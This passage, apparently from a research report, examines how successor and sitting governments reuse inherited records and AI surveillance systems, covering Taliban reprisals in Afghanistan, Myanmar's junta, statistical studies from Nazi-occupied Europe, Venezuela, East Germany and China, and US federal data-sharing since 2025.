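UNAMA's *A barrier to securing peace* (2023) has the count with the clearest method. UNAMA, the UN mission in Afghanistan, counted a case only if it had credible reports that members of the Taliban authorities were responsible. Between August 2021 and June 2023 it documented at least 800 violations against former officials and security personnel, including 218 killings, 14 enforced disappearances and more than 424 arbitrary arrests. Almost half the killings happened before the end of 2021. The Taliban had announced a general amnesty on the day they took Kabul, and they told UNAMA they knew of no breaches.

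The cases in UNAMA's account involve older methods of identification than fingerprint matching. Ten days after the takeover, Taliban fighters pulled a former policeman out of a car, looked through his phone and found photographs of him with Interior Ministry officials. He said he was a student. His family recovered his body three days later. In Faryab, a member of the security forces shot a former local policeman who had reportedly taken part in killing his brother. The Taliban could identify one employee of the old intelligence service without a database because he kept reporting for duty and signing the attendance sheet. They sent him home and later arrested him.

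Some interrogations suggest that the Taliban often did not have the information they wanted on file or did not look for it. One detainee said men beat him with a plastic cable and told him they would continue until he revealed his "real position in the previous government". Another man, accused of commanding a militia, told the police that he had worked in a civilian department for 15 years and that they could check the attendance sheet. EUAA's *Motives and victim profiles* reports that officials also pressed former policewomen for their colleagues' contact details. A searchable payroll would have reduced the need for such questions, although officials might still have wanted current phone numbers.

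Killings are more firmly linked to ordinary personnel files than to the scanners. Rimmer cites an earlier Human Rights Watch investigation, from November 2021, which documented that the Taliban used employment records to identify former security personnel for arrest and execution in their first months in power. When the Taliban took over the intelligence service, they also obtained information about its possible informants.

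The best evidence that the Taliban have made regular use of biometrics comes from security-force employment and vehicle registration. According to EUAA's *Treatment of certain profiles and groups of the population*, published in January 2026, they have used biometrics to identify people who served the former government and dismiss them from the new security forces. Former soldiers also told researchers in 2024 that police sometimes refused to register their vehicles after the required biometric check showed that they had served in the old army. The Taliban can evidently check people who appear in person against a record they inherited or have since compiled, without having to go out and search for them.

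Belkis Wille, who worked on the Human Rights Watch investigation, acknowledged to Coda Story that the Taliban have other ways to gather information, but argued that the databases give them more information on more people, more easily, and make it harder to stay hidden. The refused registrations fit that claim. She made a stronger claim to Context, that people in hiding had "no way to avoid detection" because of scans at checkpoints. But the commander in the Human Rights Watch investigation had seen Taliban at checkpoints comparing people with lists of names and photographs, which are easier to get past than a fingerprint reader. People in hiding had to plan for the worst either way. One woman who had worked in the attorney general's office burned her documents in a sink and spent the next year moving between houses, never staying more than two weeks in one.

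How much the data contributed to the killings overall has become a political question in Britain. In February 2022 the British defence ministry accidentally disclosed details of about 18,800 Afghans who had applied to move to the United Kingdom, and of their relatives. Rimmer, who was asked to judge how much danger the leak had added, concluded that it had probably added little, because the Taliban had already inherited so much data and local people usually knew who had worked for whom. He found little evidence of an organized campaign of retribution, and he believed the Taliban now pursue mainly people they see as a current threat.

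Rimmer repeated to MPs in the House of Commons Defence Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026) that a lack of data would not have stopped the Taliban if they had wanted such a campaign. He acknowledged that much of his material was anecdotal. One witness had told him that the Taliban were deliberately hunting former soldiers, but he could not corroborate this. The MPs pointed out that his conclusion suited a government that wanted to close an expensive resettlement scheme, though he denied any pressure. Asylos' *Afghanistan* (2025) reports a charity's survey of people affected by the leak, in which 350 respondents described 49 killings of relatives or former colleagues and 210 house searches by the Taliban. The respondents volunteered to take part, and the survey did not record who had carried out the killings.

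Reprisals have not stopped. Military Times' *Despite Taliban amnesty declaration, killings of US allies persist* (2025), a joint investigation with Lighthouse Reports, identified 110 killings of former Afghan forces since 2023. Amu TV's *UNAMA says 14 former security personnel killed in Afghanistan in three months* gives the UN's count for one recent quarter. These killings are terrible, but their number is very small compared with the half a million payroll records. EUAA's sources also report that killings fell in some places where local tribes negotiated settlements with the Taliban, although the settlements did not change the data the Taliban held. The Taliban's intentions therefore seem to have limited the killings more than any limits on their access to data did. Those intentions could change, and most of the people in the records are still exposed.

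### The Taliban's own cameras

The Taliban have built up a monitoring system of their own. In 2023 they said they had more than 62,000 cameras. Dawn's *Taliban looking to emulate US mass surveillance network* (2023), a Reuters report, puts them in Kabul and other cities, with one central control room, while Siddique, in *The Azadi Briefing*, puts them all in Kabul. The Interior Ministry planned to extend the network nationwide over four years. Its spokesman said officials were working on a security map of the capital and already had two to draw on, one that the Americans had made for the previous government and one from Turkey. The Taliban had thus inherited a surveillance design that the previous government never finished building.

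The Taliban still needed a supplier for the camera network. Their spokesman described a "simple chat" with the Chinese company Huawei, and Bloomberg reported a verbal agreement, but Huawei said nobody had discussed a plan. Some analysts doubted the Taliban could afford the network. Amnesty International's *Afghanistan* (2023) warned that the network would further erode privacy and freedom of assembly. By February 2025 the police in Kabul were showing BBC reporters a control room for some 90,000 cameras, with facial recognition software. The cameras' official purpose is to fight crime and the Islamic State group, which has carried out major attacks in Afghan cities. They also cover the streets where security forces have broken up women's protests.

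### Myanmar after the coup

Myanmar's army had some control over the country's monitoring infrastructure before the 2021 coup. Under the 2008 constitution, the commander-in-chief chose the minister of home affairs, who ran the police, even while Aung San Suu Kyi's elected party governed. In December 2020, weeks before the coup, the authorities switched on 335 cameras in the capital, Naypyidaw, as part of a "Safe City" project. The system could recognise faces and licence plates and alert the police to anyone on a wanted list. To repurpose it after the coup, the junta needed only to change the list. Huawei had supplied equipment for the project but said the recognition technology was not its own.

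The junta also inherited many paper records. Local officials kept a list of the members of each household, and citizens carried registration cards that recorded ethnicity and religion. People had to give their card number to register a mobile phone, which connected the identity records to the telephone network.

Within two weeks of taking power, Myanmar's military suspended parts of the privacy law that had required a warrant for searches and for intercepting messages. On the same day, 13 February 2021, it restored the duty to report overnight guests to local officials, which the elected parliament had abolished in 2016. Police could again use a decades-old method that needs no computer, entering a house at night, comparing the people asleep there with the household list and asking about anyone who was not on it.

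Intercepting calls and messages in Myanmar depended on private companies. Reuters reported in May 2021 that in the months before the coup, the authorities had ordered telephone and internet companies to install equipment that would let the army listen to calls, read messages and locate users without asking the companies each time. Telenor, which is majority-owned by the Norwegian state, had about 18 million customers in Myanmar. In July 2021 it agreed to sell its business there to M1 Group, a Lebanese investment firm, for $105 million. It later explained that the junta was pressing it to activate the interception equipment, and that doing so could breach European sanctions.

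Campaigners asked Telenor to delete its customers' call records before it left. Telenor said that doing so would break local law and endanger its employees. In March 2022 the sale went through, giving a Myanmar conglomerate, Shwe Byain Phyu, the majority stake. The United States later sanctioned the conglomerate over its links to the army. The new owners received the network, the local staff and the stored records. By leaving, Telenor avoided operating the equipment itself, but its customers were left with an operator less able to refuse the army's demands.

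The junta has since combined several kinds of records in its Person Scrutinization and Monitoring System. Checkpoint officials and hotels that report their guests use it to check identities against lists of wanted people. The system became more threatening to young people after the junta began enforcing conscription in 2024, because a routine check could now identify someone avoiding the army. The junta has announced arrests made through the system, but outsiders cannot easily verify these announcements or tell how many of those arrested were political opponents. A government that wants people to fear such a system also has good reason to exaggerate what it can do.

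### What worked at once

In both countries, the new rulers could immediately use any information that could be read without a password or a supplier's help. In Afghanistan this meant personnel files, attendance sheets and the photographs on people's phones, and in Myanmar, household lists. Myanmar's cameras were an exception among the digital systems. They were immediately usable because they were new, stood in the capital and belonged to a police force that already answered to a general.

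Neither regime could assume that it would keep the existing government staff. EUAA reports that most male civil servants in Afghanistan returned to work under the Taliban, who sent most of the women home. The Taliban dismissed most former security personnel but kept or recalled some with specialist skills, and they have gradually replaced many civil servants with loyalists. In Myanmar, a mass strike after the coup emptied many government offices, but the police and the army, which mattered most for surveillance, largely stayed in place.

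The location of the servers made the larger difference. The Taliban could not physically reach the Pentagon's central database, and if the reports about the army payroll are correct, its contents were also out of reach by the time the Taliban arrived. Myanmar's operators kept their equipment and customer records inside the country, where soldiers could physically get to them.

Foreign vendors could withhold help, but this mostly delayed the new rulers rather than stopping them. The Taliban detained employees of a company that would not maintain its system, and later looked elsewhere for a camera supplier. Myanmar's junta waited eight months for the sale of Telenor's Myanmar business to go through. It also extended its camera network to more cities, buying Chinese equipment through local firms.

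## Statistical studies of whether records and surveillance strengthen a regime

The histories of Amsterdam and Kabul show officials using files, but they can't show what would have happened without them. To estimate the effect of records and surveillance, researchers have compared places or people that a regime recorded or watched to different degrees in Nazi-occupied Europe, Venezuela, East Germany and China. They looked at deaths, wages, trust and protests, which are easier to measure than whether a regime stayed in power because of its records. None of them measured that directly.

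### Registration and death rates in occupied Europe

Many historians have held that the Nazis had to register Jews before they could murder them. Registration here means a list specifically of Jews, such as the Dutch one of 1941, rather than an ordinary population register. Tammes tested a strong and a weak version of this view. In the strong version, registration was necessary, so few Jews should have died where nobody registered them. In the weak version, it only helped, so death rates should have been higher where registration was complete than where it was partial or missing.

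He sorted 21 countries and territories that Germany occupied or that collaborated with it into three classes.

| Registration of Jews | Share of Jews who died |
|---|---|
| Complete before deportation or killing | From 18% in Bulgaria to 92% around Kavala, in Greece |
| Partial, or only after major round-ups or pogroms | From 50% in Romania to 95% in Latvia |
| None | Under 10% in Denmark, 90% to 100% in the other three |

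A straight line fitted to these figures shows the death rate rising by 10.6 percentage points with each step down the table, towards less registration. Both versions predict the opposite. If registration made no difference, chance would still produce a slope at least this steep, in either direction, about one time in five (p = 0.196). Researchers usually want that figure to be below one in twenty.

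Even without the regression, individual cases refute the claim that persecution requires registration. When the Germans registered the Jews of Riga in September 1941, they and their Latvian helpers had already been shooting people for two months. In Vilnius, the Germans pressed the new Jewish Council for a list of residents, never got one, and drove people into the ghetto anyway. A survivor from the region around Kavala said registration there was unnecessary because everyone knew who was Jewish.

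Missing records were only part of what happened in Denmark, so the case supports the strong version less than it seems to. In September 1943 the leaders of the Jewish community moved their papers to public archives, and German raids on the community's offices found little. But the plan to arrest the country's 8,000 Jews also leaked, a rabbi warned his congregation, and resistance groups took about 7,200 people to Sweden by boat. Many of them would presumably have escaped by boat even if the Germans had held a full list.

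To explain the pattern, Tammes distinguishes between being visible and being findable. People are visible when the authorities can learn from a card index or a map who they are and where they are supposed to live, and findable when the police can get hold of them. In October 1943 an SS officer named Dannecker went to round up the Jews of Rome with a stolen membership list, a second list from the Interior Ministry and a map. Rumours of the raid had circulated for days, and many people had left or hidden. In eastern Europe, by contrast, Jews often lived close together and neighbours or local police pointed them out, so the killers could find them without a file.

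### Weak points in the comparison

In western Europe the killers relied mainly on addresses, summonses and trains, while in the Baltic states, Ukraine and Belarus they shot most of their victims in or near their home towns. Registration was rarest in the east, where the killers needed it least. Tammes also notes that most of the countries without full registration were more strongly antisemitic. The upward slope probably reflects these differences rather than any protection from lists. Within north-western Europe the pattern reverses. Denmark, the only country there without registration, had by far the lowest death rate, and the Netherlands had the highest, at 73%. This comparison cannot settle the question, because Denmark is a single case and neutral Sweden was a short boat trip away.

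The sample is also very small, with only four territories in the class without registration. Working back from the slope and the p-value gives a 95% range of roughly −6 to +27 points per step. So the figures are compatible with registration having raised death rates somewhat, even before allowing for the difference between east and west. Many of the eastern death rates are estimates pieced together from pre-war counts, numbers of survivors and German reports.

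Tammes thought his second comparison gave stronger evidence against the weak version. It covered 122 Dutch municipalities with at least 25 Jewish residents. Survival rates ranged from under 10% to more than 75%, although all the municipalities had registered Jews under the same rules. Zeeland, where officials had started their lists first, had the highest survival rate of any province.

This comparison cannot isolate the effect of registration, because registration did not vary. The differences in survival show that other factors mattered a great deal, but registration may still have raised or lowered survival everywhere. The Dutch figures cannot show how many people would have survived if no municipality had kept a list, and Tammes concedes that the high Dutch toll seems partly due to registration.

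His own examples suggest that registration was most dangerous when combined with a willing police force. In Amsterdam, police under a collaborating chief used the addresses to fetch thousands of people from their homes in the evenings, and the Germans deported and murdered 75% of the city's Jews. In Belgium, 65% of the Jews in Antwerp died, but only 37% of those in Brussels. The historians he cites attribute the difference to both Antwerp's more thorough registration and its more cooperative police, and with so few cities nobody can separate the two effects.

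The persecutors themselves ordered most of the lists in the study. Exceptions included a 1939 list of Jewish residents, with occupations and addresses, that the Germans found in Thessaloniki. But the study's three classes do not separate inherited lists from new ones, or countries with a good general address register from those without one. The study therefore provides little evidence about the kind of system that a trustworthy government is likely to build and a later one could capture.

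### Luebke and Milton's claim

In *Locating the victim*, Luebke and Milton (1994) argued that registration helped the Nazis stamp identity papers with a "J", introduce the yellow star and issue work permits and ration cards, and that it was necessary for raids, internment and deportation.

That claim is narrower than the one Tammes refutes, which is about murder. Shootings outside Riga do not show that the Germans could have filled trains from Amsterdam without addresses. But "necessary" is still too strong, because the SS did deport people without lists. In the formerly Italian-held part of France, for example, they seized men in the street and deported those who were circumcised. Tammes's figures do little to weaken the more modest claim that mass deportation from western European cities depended heavily on lists.

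Researchers also disagree about which records the Nazis used. Aly and Roth, in *The Nazi Census*, treat the 1939 census in annexed Austria as central to the registration of Jews. Kistermann (1997), in *Locating the victims*, disputes that the authorities used the German censuses of 1925, 1933 and 1939 in the Holocaust. Exner and Schimany doubt that officials drew up transport lists from the 1939 returns, since the addresses were out of date by early 1941, but they think the summary tables helped with planning.

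The US Holocaust Memorial Museum's *Locating the Victims* describes how persecutors used both local knowledge and paper records, including membership lists of Jewish communities, parish registers, tax records and police files. It also rejects the popular idea that finding the victims depended on modern technology. Officials could use punched-card machines to count the Jews in a city, but a count was less useful to police than individual addresses.

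### A searchable list of petition signers in Venezuela

Between late 2002 and the end of 2003, more than 4.7 million Venezuelans signed at least one of three petitions for a vote on removing the elected president, Hugo Chávez. The third petition led to a recall vote in August 2004, which he won. Before that petition, Chávez had said on national television that everyone who signed against him would be "registered for history", with a name, an identity card number and a fingerprint. A pro-government legislator, Luis Tascón, put the signers' names online. He said this would let people check whether the opposition had forged their signatures.

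In spring 2004 a computer program called Maisanta made the list of people who had signed the third petition searchable by identity card number. It covered all 12.4 million registered voters and showed whether each had signed, along with their address and date of birth. Its makers had also linked the electoral roll to welfare records, so it showed any participation in several government social programmes. After the recall vote, the program spread through the public sector. The signatures existed only because the 1999 constitution let citizens petition to recall an official, so a democratic check had produced the list of opponents.

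*The Price of Political Opposition* (Hsieh, Miguel and colleagues, 2009) used the program as data. The researchers matched voters to the national household survey by sex, date of birth and neighbourhood, which gave them 145,937 people interviewed between 1997 and 2006. They compared changes in signers' earnings and employment with those of people who had signed nothing. The gap between the two groups was steady until 2004. In 2005 and 2006 the signers' earnings fell by about 5% relative to the others, and their employment rate fell by 1.5 percentage points. The journal version (Hsieh, Miguel and colleagues, 2011) put the fall in employment at 1.3 points.

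People who had signed the third petition earned about 9% less. Those who had signed only the first or second had no measurable loss, although their names had also been online. Only the third list was in the program, which suggests that a convenient search tool caused harm that a public list had not.

The contrast has other possible explanations. By the third petition the government was openly threatening signers, and people who stopped signing then may have been more careful to avoid trouble at work. Earnings among third-petition signers had also fallen by about 3% in 2003 and 2004, mostly before the program was widely used.

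Hsieh and colleagues ruled out a downturn in the kinds of jobs signers held as the explanation for their losses. Signers were better educated than other voters and more likely to live in Caracas, but non-signers with more schooling, or in the same kinds of occupation and industry, suffered no significant loss. Signers also became less likely to work in the public sector, where the government could most easily dismiss them, and more likely to work informally. In a separate 2008 survey, 24% of people who had changed jobs because of a layoff said they had been laid off for their political opinions.

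This is the clearest statistical evidence that a list can help a government punish its opponents. It does not show that the punishment worked, because the researchers did not measure whether signers stopped opposing Chávez.

### The after-effects of Stasi informers

The Stasi got many of its reports from informers, who kept their ordinary jobs and secretly reported on friends, neighbours and colleagues. In the 1980s it had about 142,000 informers, 0.84% of the East German population. *The Long-Term Costs of Government Surveillance* (Lichter, Löffler and Siegloch, 2019) estimates how living among more informers affected people after East Germany ceased to exist.

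A simple comparison of counties would mislead, since the Stasi may have recruited more informers in places that were already distrustful or rebellious. Lichter and colleagues therefore compared neighbouring counties on either side of a district border. East Germany's central government decided almost everything, but the Stasi's district offices chose their own methods, so these neighbours could have quite different numbers of informers. The researchers also predicted each county's share of informers from the average in the rest of its district, so that the county's own peculiarities would not produce the result.

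The researchers took their outcome data from a household survey that first interviewed East Germans in June 1990 and followed them until 2010, even if they moved away. They classed people by where they had lived before the Berlin Wall fell. The table shows the effect of a one-standard-deviation increase in informers, equal to 0.14% of a county's population, or more than a third of the average share of informers.

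| Outcome after reunification | Effect of more informers |
|---|---|
| Trust in strangers | Lower by 0.10 standard deviations |
| Interest in politics | Lower by 0.26 standard deviations |
| Intention to vote | Lower by 4.5 percentage points |
| Monthly income of people in work | Lower by 84 euros |
| Time spent unemployed | Higher by 1.4 percentage points |
| Chance of becoming self-employed | Lower by 1.6 percentage points |

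Lichter and colleagues report the same pattern in the version they published in a journal in 2021.

The design works only if nothing else that mattered changed at the district borders. Districts could not make laws, which supports this assumption. The paired counties also looked similar before the war in turnout, unemployment and religion, though that check used only 102 observations and could have missed modest differences. A zealous district leadership might still have harmed people in ways unrelated to informers.

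Everyone in the sample had lived under the Stasi, so the estimates measure the effect of more surveillance compared with somewhat less, rather than with none. They also don't show that informers kept the regime in power. East Germany collapsed in 1989 with one of the densest informer networks in history. But if surveillance leaves people less trusting and less interested in politics for two decades, they may also find it harder to rebuild democratic checks after a capture ends.

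### Face recognition and protest in China

The most direct test of whether AI surveillance reduces opposition comes from China. In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) combined news-based records of 9,267 episodes of unrest between 2014 and 2020 with government purchasing contracts from 2013 to 2019, including 28,023 that police and other security bodies had signed with face recognition firms. They compared prefectures, the level of government below the province, from one quarter to the next.

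They found that security agencies bought more face recognition after unrest. A one standard deviation increase in unrest was followed by an increase in purchases of about 0.20 standard deviations in the next quarter. To check that the unrest caused the purchases, they used the weather, since thunder and heavy rain affect whether people gather but should have little direct influence on police contracts. This method gave a larger estimate of 0.35 to 0.38 standard deviations.

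Testing whether the technology reduced unrest was harder, because police buy it where they expect trouble. Beraja and colleagues therefore looked at weather that usually goes with more unrest, and found that such weather produced less unrest in prefectures whose police had already bought more facial recognition technology. Purchases by other public bodies, such as hospitals and schools, made no such difference, which counts against the idea that these prefectures were simply richer or more modern.

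The researchers do not claim that China owes its stability mainly to AI. Their counts of unrest depend on news reports, and police who are good at identifying protesters may also be good at keeping protests out of the news, so some of the apparent fall in unrest could be a fall in reporting. But they found similar levels in other sources, including Radio Free Asia. The contracts are at least seven years old, and the software has changed a good deal since.

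Part of the effect could also come from bluffing. Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment, who has interviewed security officials in several countries, told Olvera (*How AI surveillance threatens democracy everywhere*, 2024) that agencies often present their systems as more powerful than they are and that security forces often fail to share data with one another. If the effect comes mostly from fear, a successor regime could benefit from a system that barely functions, as long as people believe it works.

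*Limited Deterrence, Strong Preemption*, an August 2026 conference paper, extends the Chinese evidence and gives some reason to doubt the bluff explanation. The researchers used 8.2 million street-view images to map surveillance cameras and compared the map with 136,330 protests. Cities with more face recognition had markedly fewer protests, especially where cameras were dense. Camera density alone had no reliable effect on a city's total number of protests. Cameras discouraged protests within about 200 metres, but some of those protests may have moved a few streets away.

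The pattern fits better with police using the software to identify organizers and stop them early than with fear deterring protesters. Cameras are the visible part of the system, so if fear were the main mechanism, more cameras should reduce protest across a city. The city-level result is only an association, and cities that buy a lot of face recognition may have more capable police in other respects. If the result holds up, a regime that captures a camera network without the face recognition software gains much less than one would expect from the number of cameras.

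Outside China the evidence is thinner. Olvera reports that, in Beraja's data, mature democracies that imported surveillance AI did not become less democratic, while weak ones did, whether they bought from China or the United States. This gives some support to the view that institutions matter more than technology. But leaders who are already dismantling checks on their power may be the most eager buyers, and the data cannot show whether the purchases or the democratic decline came first.

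### Records and the people who act on them

Records seem to matter most when the people doing the punishing could not otherwise identify their targets, as at the Rwandan roadblocks. A list added little around Kavala. But in Venezuela, where an official could not tell by looking at an employee whether she had signed a petition, a searchable list was associated with measurable losses.

Someone also has to be willing to act on the record. Maisanta listed who had signed, but officials and managers decided whom to dismiss. Amsterdam's police made the address lists deadlier than they might have been in a town where the police were reluctant to help. Willing helpers are often not hard to find. According to historians whom Lichter and colleagues cite, the Stasi selected its own informers, generally turned volunteers away, and rarely had to force anyone to inform.

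China works hard to organize this kind of help. The Social Science Research Council's *Under Watchful Eyes* describes local agents who regularly visit people the authorities consider a threat, record who has moved in or out, and try to settle complaints before they become protests. Agents who fail in these duties lose points and pay. For this reason, The Diplomat's *The Sentinel State* (2024) argues that Chinese equipment will really improve other authoritarian governments' surveillance, but that they will not match China's without a similar party organization.

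A successor regime that takes over a state's files and cameras may still need a great many people, though some evidence suggests it will need fewer than before. Beraja and colleagues found that Chinese security agencies that had bought more face recognition later hired fewer police, and that more of the new recruits worked at desks.

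## AI surveillance systems turned to new purposes by governments in office

A government that stays in office can also repurpose a monitoring system, and can do so more easily than an occupier or a junta because it already has the passwords, supplier contracts and staff. In June 2026, Sania and colleagues published a comparison of six AI systems, looking for features that help officials use such systems for authoritarian ends. They expected these features to differ substantially between democracies and autocracies, but found no clear division.

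### Six systems compared

The researchers chose surveillance or threat-prediction systems that had enough public documentation in English and credible evidence of machine learning or similar statistical methods. They also wanted a range of political regimes, which they judged by ratings from V-Dem and Freedom House, an American group that grades countries on political rights.

| System | Where used | V-Dem's class in the study | Stated purpose | Status in the study |
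|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flock Safety licence plate readers | United States | Liberal democracy | Policing | Expanding |
| Live face recognition vans | United Kingdom | Electoral democracy | Finding suspects | Expanding |
| SlimmeCheck | Amsterdam | Liberal democracy | Detecting welfare fraud | Dropped |
| Lavender | Gaza, by Israel's army | Electoral democracy | Identifying militants | Reportedly no longer in use |
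| Integrated Joint Operations Platform (IJOP) | Xinjiang, China | Closed autocracy | Identifying security threats | Expanding |
| Sfera | Moscow | Electoral autocracy | Paying metro fares by face | Expanding |

They traced each system through ten stages: original idea, official justification, purchase, design, links to other systems, tests, launch, outside oversight, built-in safeguards and current state. They worked from audits, procurement notices, tribunal testimony, leaked screenshots and press investigations, most of which they read in July and August 2025.

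Several of the systems draw on records from offices unrelated to policing. Police in Xinjiang use IJOP to monitor the Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim minority, and it collects medical, utility and location data as well as second-hand car records. Officials can also record that a resident has donated to a mosque, and some of the cameras that feed the platform run software meant to identify Uyghurs. IJOP's data collection was sophisticated, but investigators found that simple fixed rules, rather than machine learning, determined whom the police detained.

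Surveillance systems also differ in what rules govern them and whether anyone follows those rules. Britain has only a patchwork of recommendations on live face recognition, so the police officers operating it largely decide for themselves what use is proportionate. Israel's army has said that its analysts check every target recommended by its AI system Lavender, but reporters who investigated the system reported that analysts spent about 20 seconds on each one, checking only that the target was male.

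Such features were likely to turn up under both kinds of regime, because Sania and colleagues searched for features that enable abuse and left the ones that prevent it to later work, and any large police database can be misused in some way. They also needed well-documented systems, which made them more likely to choose notorious ones. The study therefore shows that democracies build systems an authoritarian could use, but it gives little basis for judging how much a democracy's courts and press reduce the danger. The researchers warn against generalizing from six cases that differ so much in scale and purpose.

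### Moscow's metro and Amsterdam's welfare office

Moscow officials presented Sfera as a modernization that would speed up metro payments. By 2022, police had used the system to identify and detain 141 residents for taking part in protests. Past protesters also reported that police arrested them ahead of major holidays, before anyone had planned a demonstration.

Sfera draws on data from public services, local administration and passport files. In 2021 the newspaper *Kommersant* reported that the Moscow authorities had promised that police would not get the personal data of people who used the city's online services portal. The following year, Russia passed a law that limits how biometric data can be handled, kept and transferred, but exempts the police and the intelligence services from those limits.

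Outside investigators counted the 141 detentions, and the true number may well be higher, since police don't have to tell detainees how they found them. The count also doesn't show whether those people had signed up to pay by face. If the system can match a face on camera with a passport photograph, refusing the payment service gives a rider little protection.

Amsterdam's welfare department built SlimmeCheck to flag benefit applications that might be fraudulent. When the developers tested the model, they found that it wrongly flagged applicants without Dutch citizenship, and those with non-Western nationalities, more often than others. The city then ran a pilot, worked with outside evaluators and published the results. Officials later dropped the model, citing data showing that it performed worse than the existing way of checking applications. Sania and colleagues recommend that governments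 set performance limits before a pilot begins, partly because clear test results let officials abandon a project without embarrassment.

Amsterdam's tests measured whether the model did its stated job accurately and fairly. A more accurate model would probably have passed, however useful it might have been to a later government. Moscow also disclosed results from its pilot, and Sfera was useful against protesters because it could recognise riders. Audits of this kind can stop a system that works badly, but they offer little protection against the repurposing of an effective one.

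Some systems may have a political use from the start. Bencherif's *How AI is upgrading African dictatorship* describes a March 2026 study which found that 11 African governments had together spent more than $2 billion on AI surveillance. The stated aim was to fight crime, but the researchers found little evidence that the cameras reduced it. They also found cameras clustered in neighbourhoods where opposition parties organize. This may reflect political targeting, but parties tend to organize in busy city districts, where one would expect more cameras anyway.

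### Federal data linking in the United States since 2025

On 20 March 2025, two months after returning to office, President Donald Trump signed an executive order against "information silos", databases that one agency keeps separate from the rest of the government. Privacy laws that Congress passed in the 1970s largely created the barriers between them. The order told agency heads to give designated officials full access to unclassified records, to share and combine records across agencies, and to obtain data from state programmes that receive federal money. Its stated purpose was to stop waste and fraud, and it relied on the president's authority over the executive branch. A president cannot repeal a statute by order, so the order applied only as far as the law allowed. Disputes since then have mostly concerned what each statute permits.

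| Data | Collected for | New use | Legal basis claimed | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tax records | Collecting tax | Finding immigrants' addresses | Exception in the tax code for criminal investigations | Court block in force on the exchange procedure |
| Medicaid records | Running public health insurance | Finding immigrants | Power to collect other agencies' data for immigration enforcement | Six items may pass, for some immigrants |
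| SAVE and Social Security records | Checking immigrants' eligibility for benefits; running Social Security | Checking voters' citizenship | 1996 law on answering states' citizenship queries | Supreme Court has let it run during the appeal |
| Flock plate readings | Solving local crimes | Finding immigrants' cars | Local police's own access and their agreements with immigration authorities | Searches continue; some cities have left |

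Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the agency within the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) that arrests and deports people, is the main recipient of the tax and Medicaid data.

### Tax and Medicaid records

Tax returns have unusually strong protection. *Appeals Court Upholds Block on IRS-ICE Taxpayer Data Sharing Agreement* (Bramwell, 2026) quotes judges who trace this protection to the Watergate scandal, which exposed the executive branch's abuse of taxpayer information. Many immigrants without legal status file returns, using numbers that the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) issues to people who cannot get a Social Security number.

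In April 2025 the IRS agreed to share immigrants' data with DHS, and several senior IRS officials left over the deal. According to Bloomberg Government's *IRS Mistakenly Shares Data on Thousands of Immigrants With ICE* (2026), ICE requested data on 1.28 million people, and the IRS could verify 47,289 of them. The IRS later admitted in court that it had mistakenly shared data on thousands of people with DHS.

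The Congressional Research Service's *Updates on Litigation over the IRS-ICE Information-Sharing Agreement* explains that the government relies on an exception for federal officers investigating non-tax crimes. Courts have considered the agreement separately from how the IRS carried it out. On 24 February 2026, the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, declined to restrict sharing under the agreement, holding that the IRS may disclose addresses to certain officials for a criminal investigation if it receives a valid request (Washington Examiner).

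That same week, Fortune's *The IRS turned over confidential taxpayer info to ICE approximately 42,695 times* (2026) reported a judge's finding that the agency had broken the law approximately 42,695 times. If those disclosures were all among the 47,289 matches, about nine in ten of the matches were disclosed illegally. The IRS had fulfilled incomplete requests and run the records through an automated process with no individual review. On 8 September the D.C. Circuit upheld an order blocking that process, which it said "indisputably contravenes" the tax code (FedScoop's *Appeals court keeps block on IRS from sharing taxpayer data with ICE*). The judges added that staff who wilfully disclose such data face civil and criminal penalties, which gives IRS employees a personal reason to refuse another bulk request.

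Data from Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes, had weaker protection. For 12 years, ICE had followed a policy against using the data, and the agency that runs Medicaid had used patients' information only for its health programmes. Both agencies were free to change their policies, and after they did, a group of states sued in July 2025. In August, Judge Vince Chhabria temporarily stopped the sharing of those states' data. He saw nothing "categorically unlawful" in DHS collecting data from other agencies, Fox News reported, but he thought the agencies had not followed a reasoned process before dropping a policy that people relied on.

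The agencies published formal notices of their plans in November, and in December the judge let some of the sharing resume. According to Axios' *Trump administration can share certain Medicaid information with ICE, judge rules* (2025), the agencies could share the citizenship, immigration status, address, phone number, date of birth and Medicaid number of people in the country illegally. He continued to block the sharing of other data because the new policies did not make clear what that data would include or why immigration officers needed it.

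The states later accused the government of flouting those limits. On 30 April 2026 the government agreed to stop using data from 22 states until the judge clarified the limits (Adlin (2026), in *Gov't Pauses Medicaid Data Use For ICE Amid Injunction Fight*). In September the judge ruled that ICE could not have data on immigrants with valid visas. He also told the two sides to work out protections for other people in the country lawfully but temporarily, according to *California judge limits ICE access to Medicaid data* (Becker's).

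### Citizenship checks on voters

Congress created the Systematic Alien Verification for Entitlements program, or SAVE, in 1986 so officials could check whether immigrants qualified for certain public benefits. For nearly four decades it searched mainly DHS's immigration files, one person at a time. Most citizens born in the United States have no such file, so officials could not use SAVE to look them up.

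In March 2025 Trump ordered DHS to give election officials a way to verify voters' citizenship. By May the department had connected SAVE to Social Security records, which cover most Americans, and opened it to bulk searches. The D.C. Circuit describes the process in *League of Women Voters v. United States Department of Homeland Security* (2026). A state uploads a list of names, birth dates and full or partial Social Security numbers. DHS sends the list to the Social Security Administration, which compares each entry with its files and returns true-or-false matches and an indicator of citizenship. If an entry with a partial number matches, DHS receives the full number for its own records.

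If an initial search does not confirm that a voter is a living citizen, SAVE can check 16 more federal systems, and then an analyst checks the records manually. If the analyst cannot confirm it either, the state is supposed to ask the voter for proof. This is ordinary record linkage, and the matching step needs no machine learning.

Social Security records are a weak source of citizenship data because the agency's staff never needed them to be current. Immigrants who become citizens do not have to tell the Social Security Administration, and a person in Virginia, called J. Doe 6 in court papers, tried to correct the record and failed. DHS had warned that the data could give "incomplete or false results". In Texas, officials made several misclassified citizens prove their citizenship and cancelled some voter registrations. One of these citizens, Nel, lost his registration after he did not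 answer a letter in time. NPR (2026) reported that he renewed his passport, showed it to county officials and was able to vote again in the spring.

The government says SAVE has verified more than 65 million voters in 26 states since May 2025 and flagged 28,635 as possible noncitizens, fewer than one in 2,000. These figures do not show how many of those flagged were noncitizens. Democracy Docket's *In latest win for voters, appeals court rejects bid* reports that investigations found many of them to be eligible citizens. But several state election chiefs told reporters that the overhaul had made SAVE more useful as one of several tools (Swenson, 2026).

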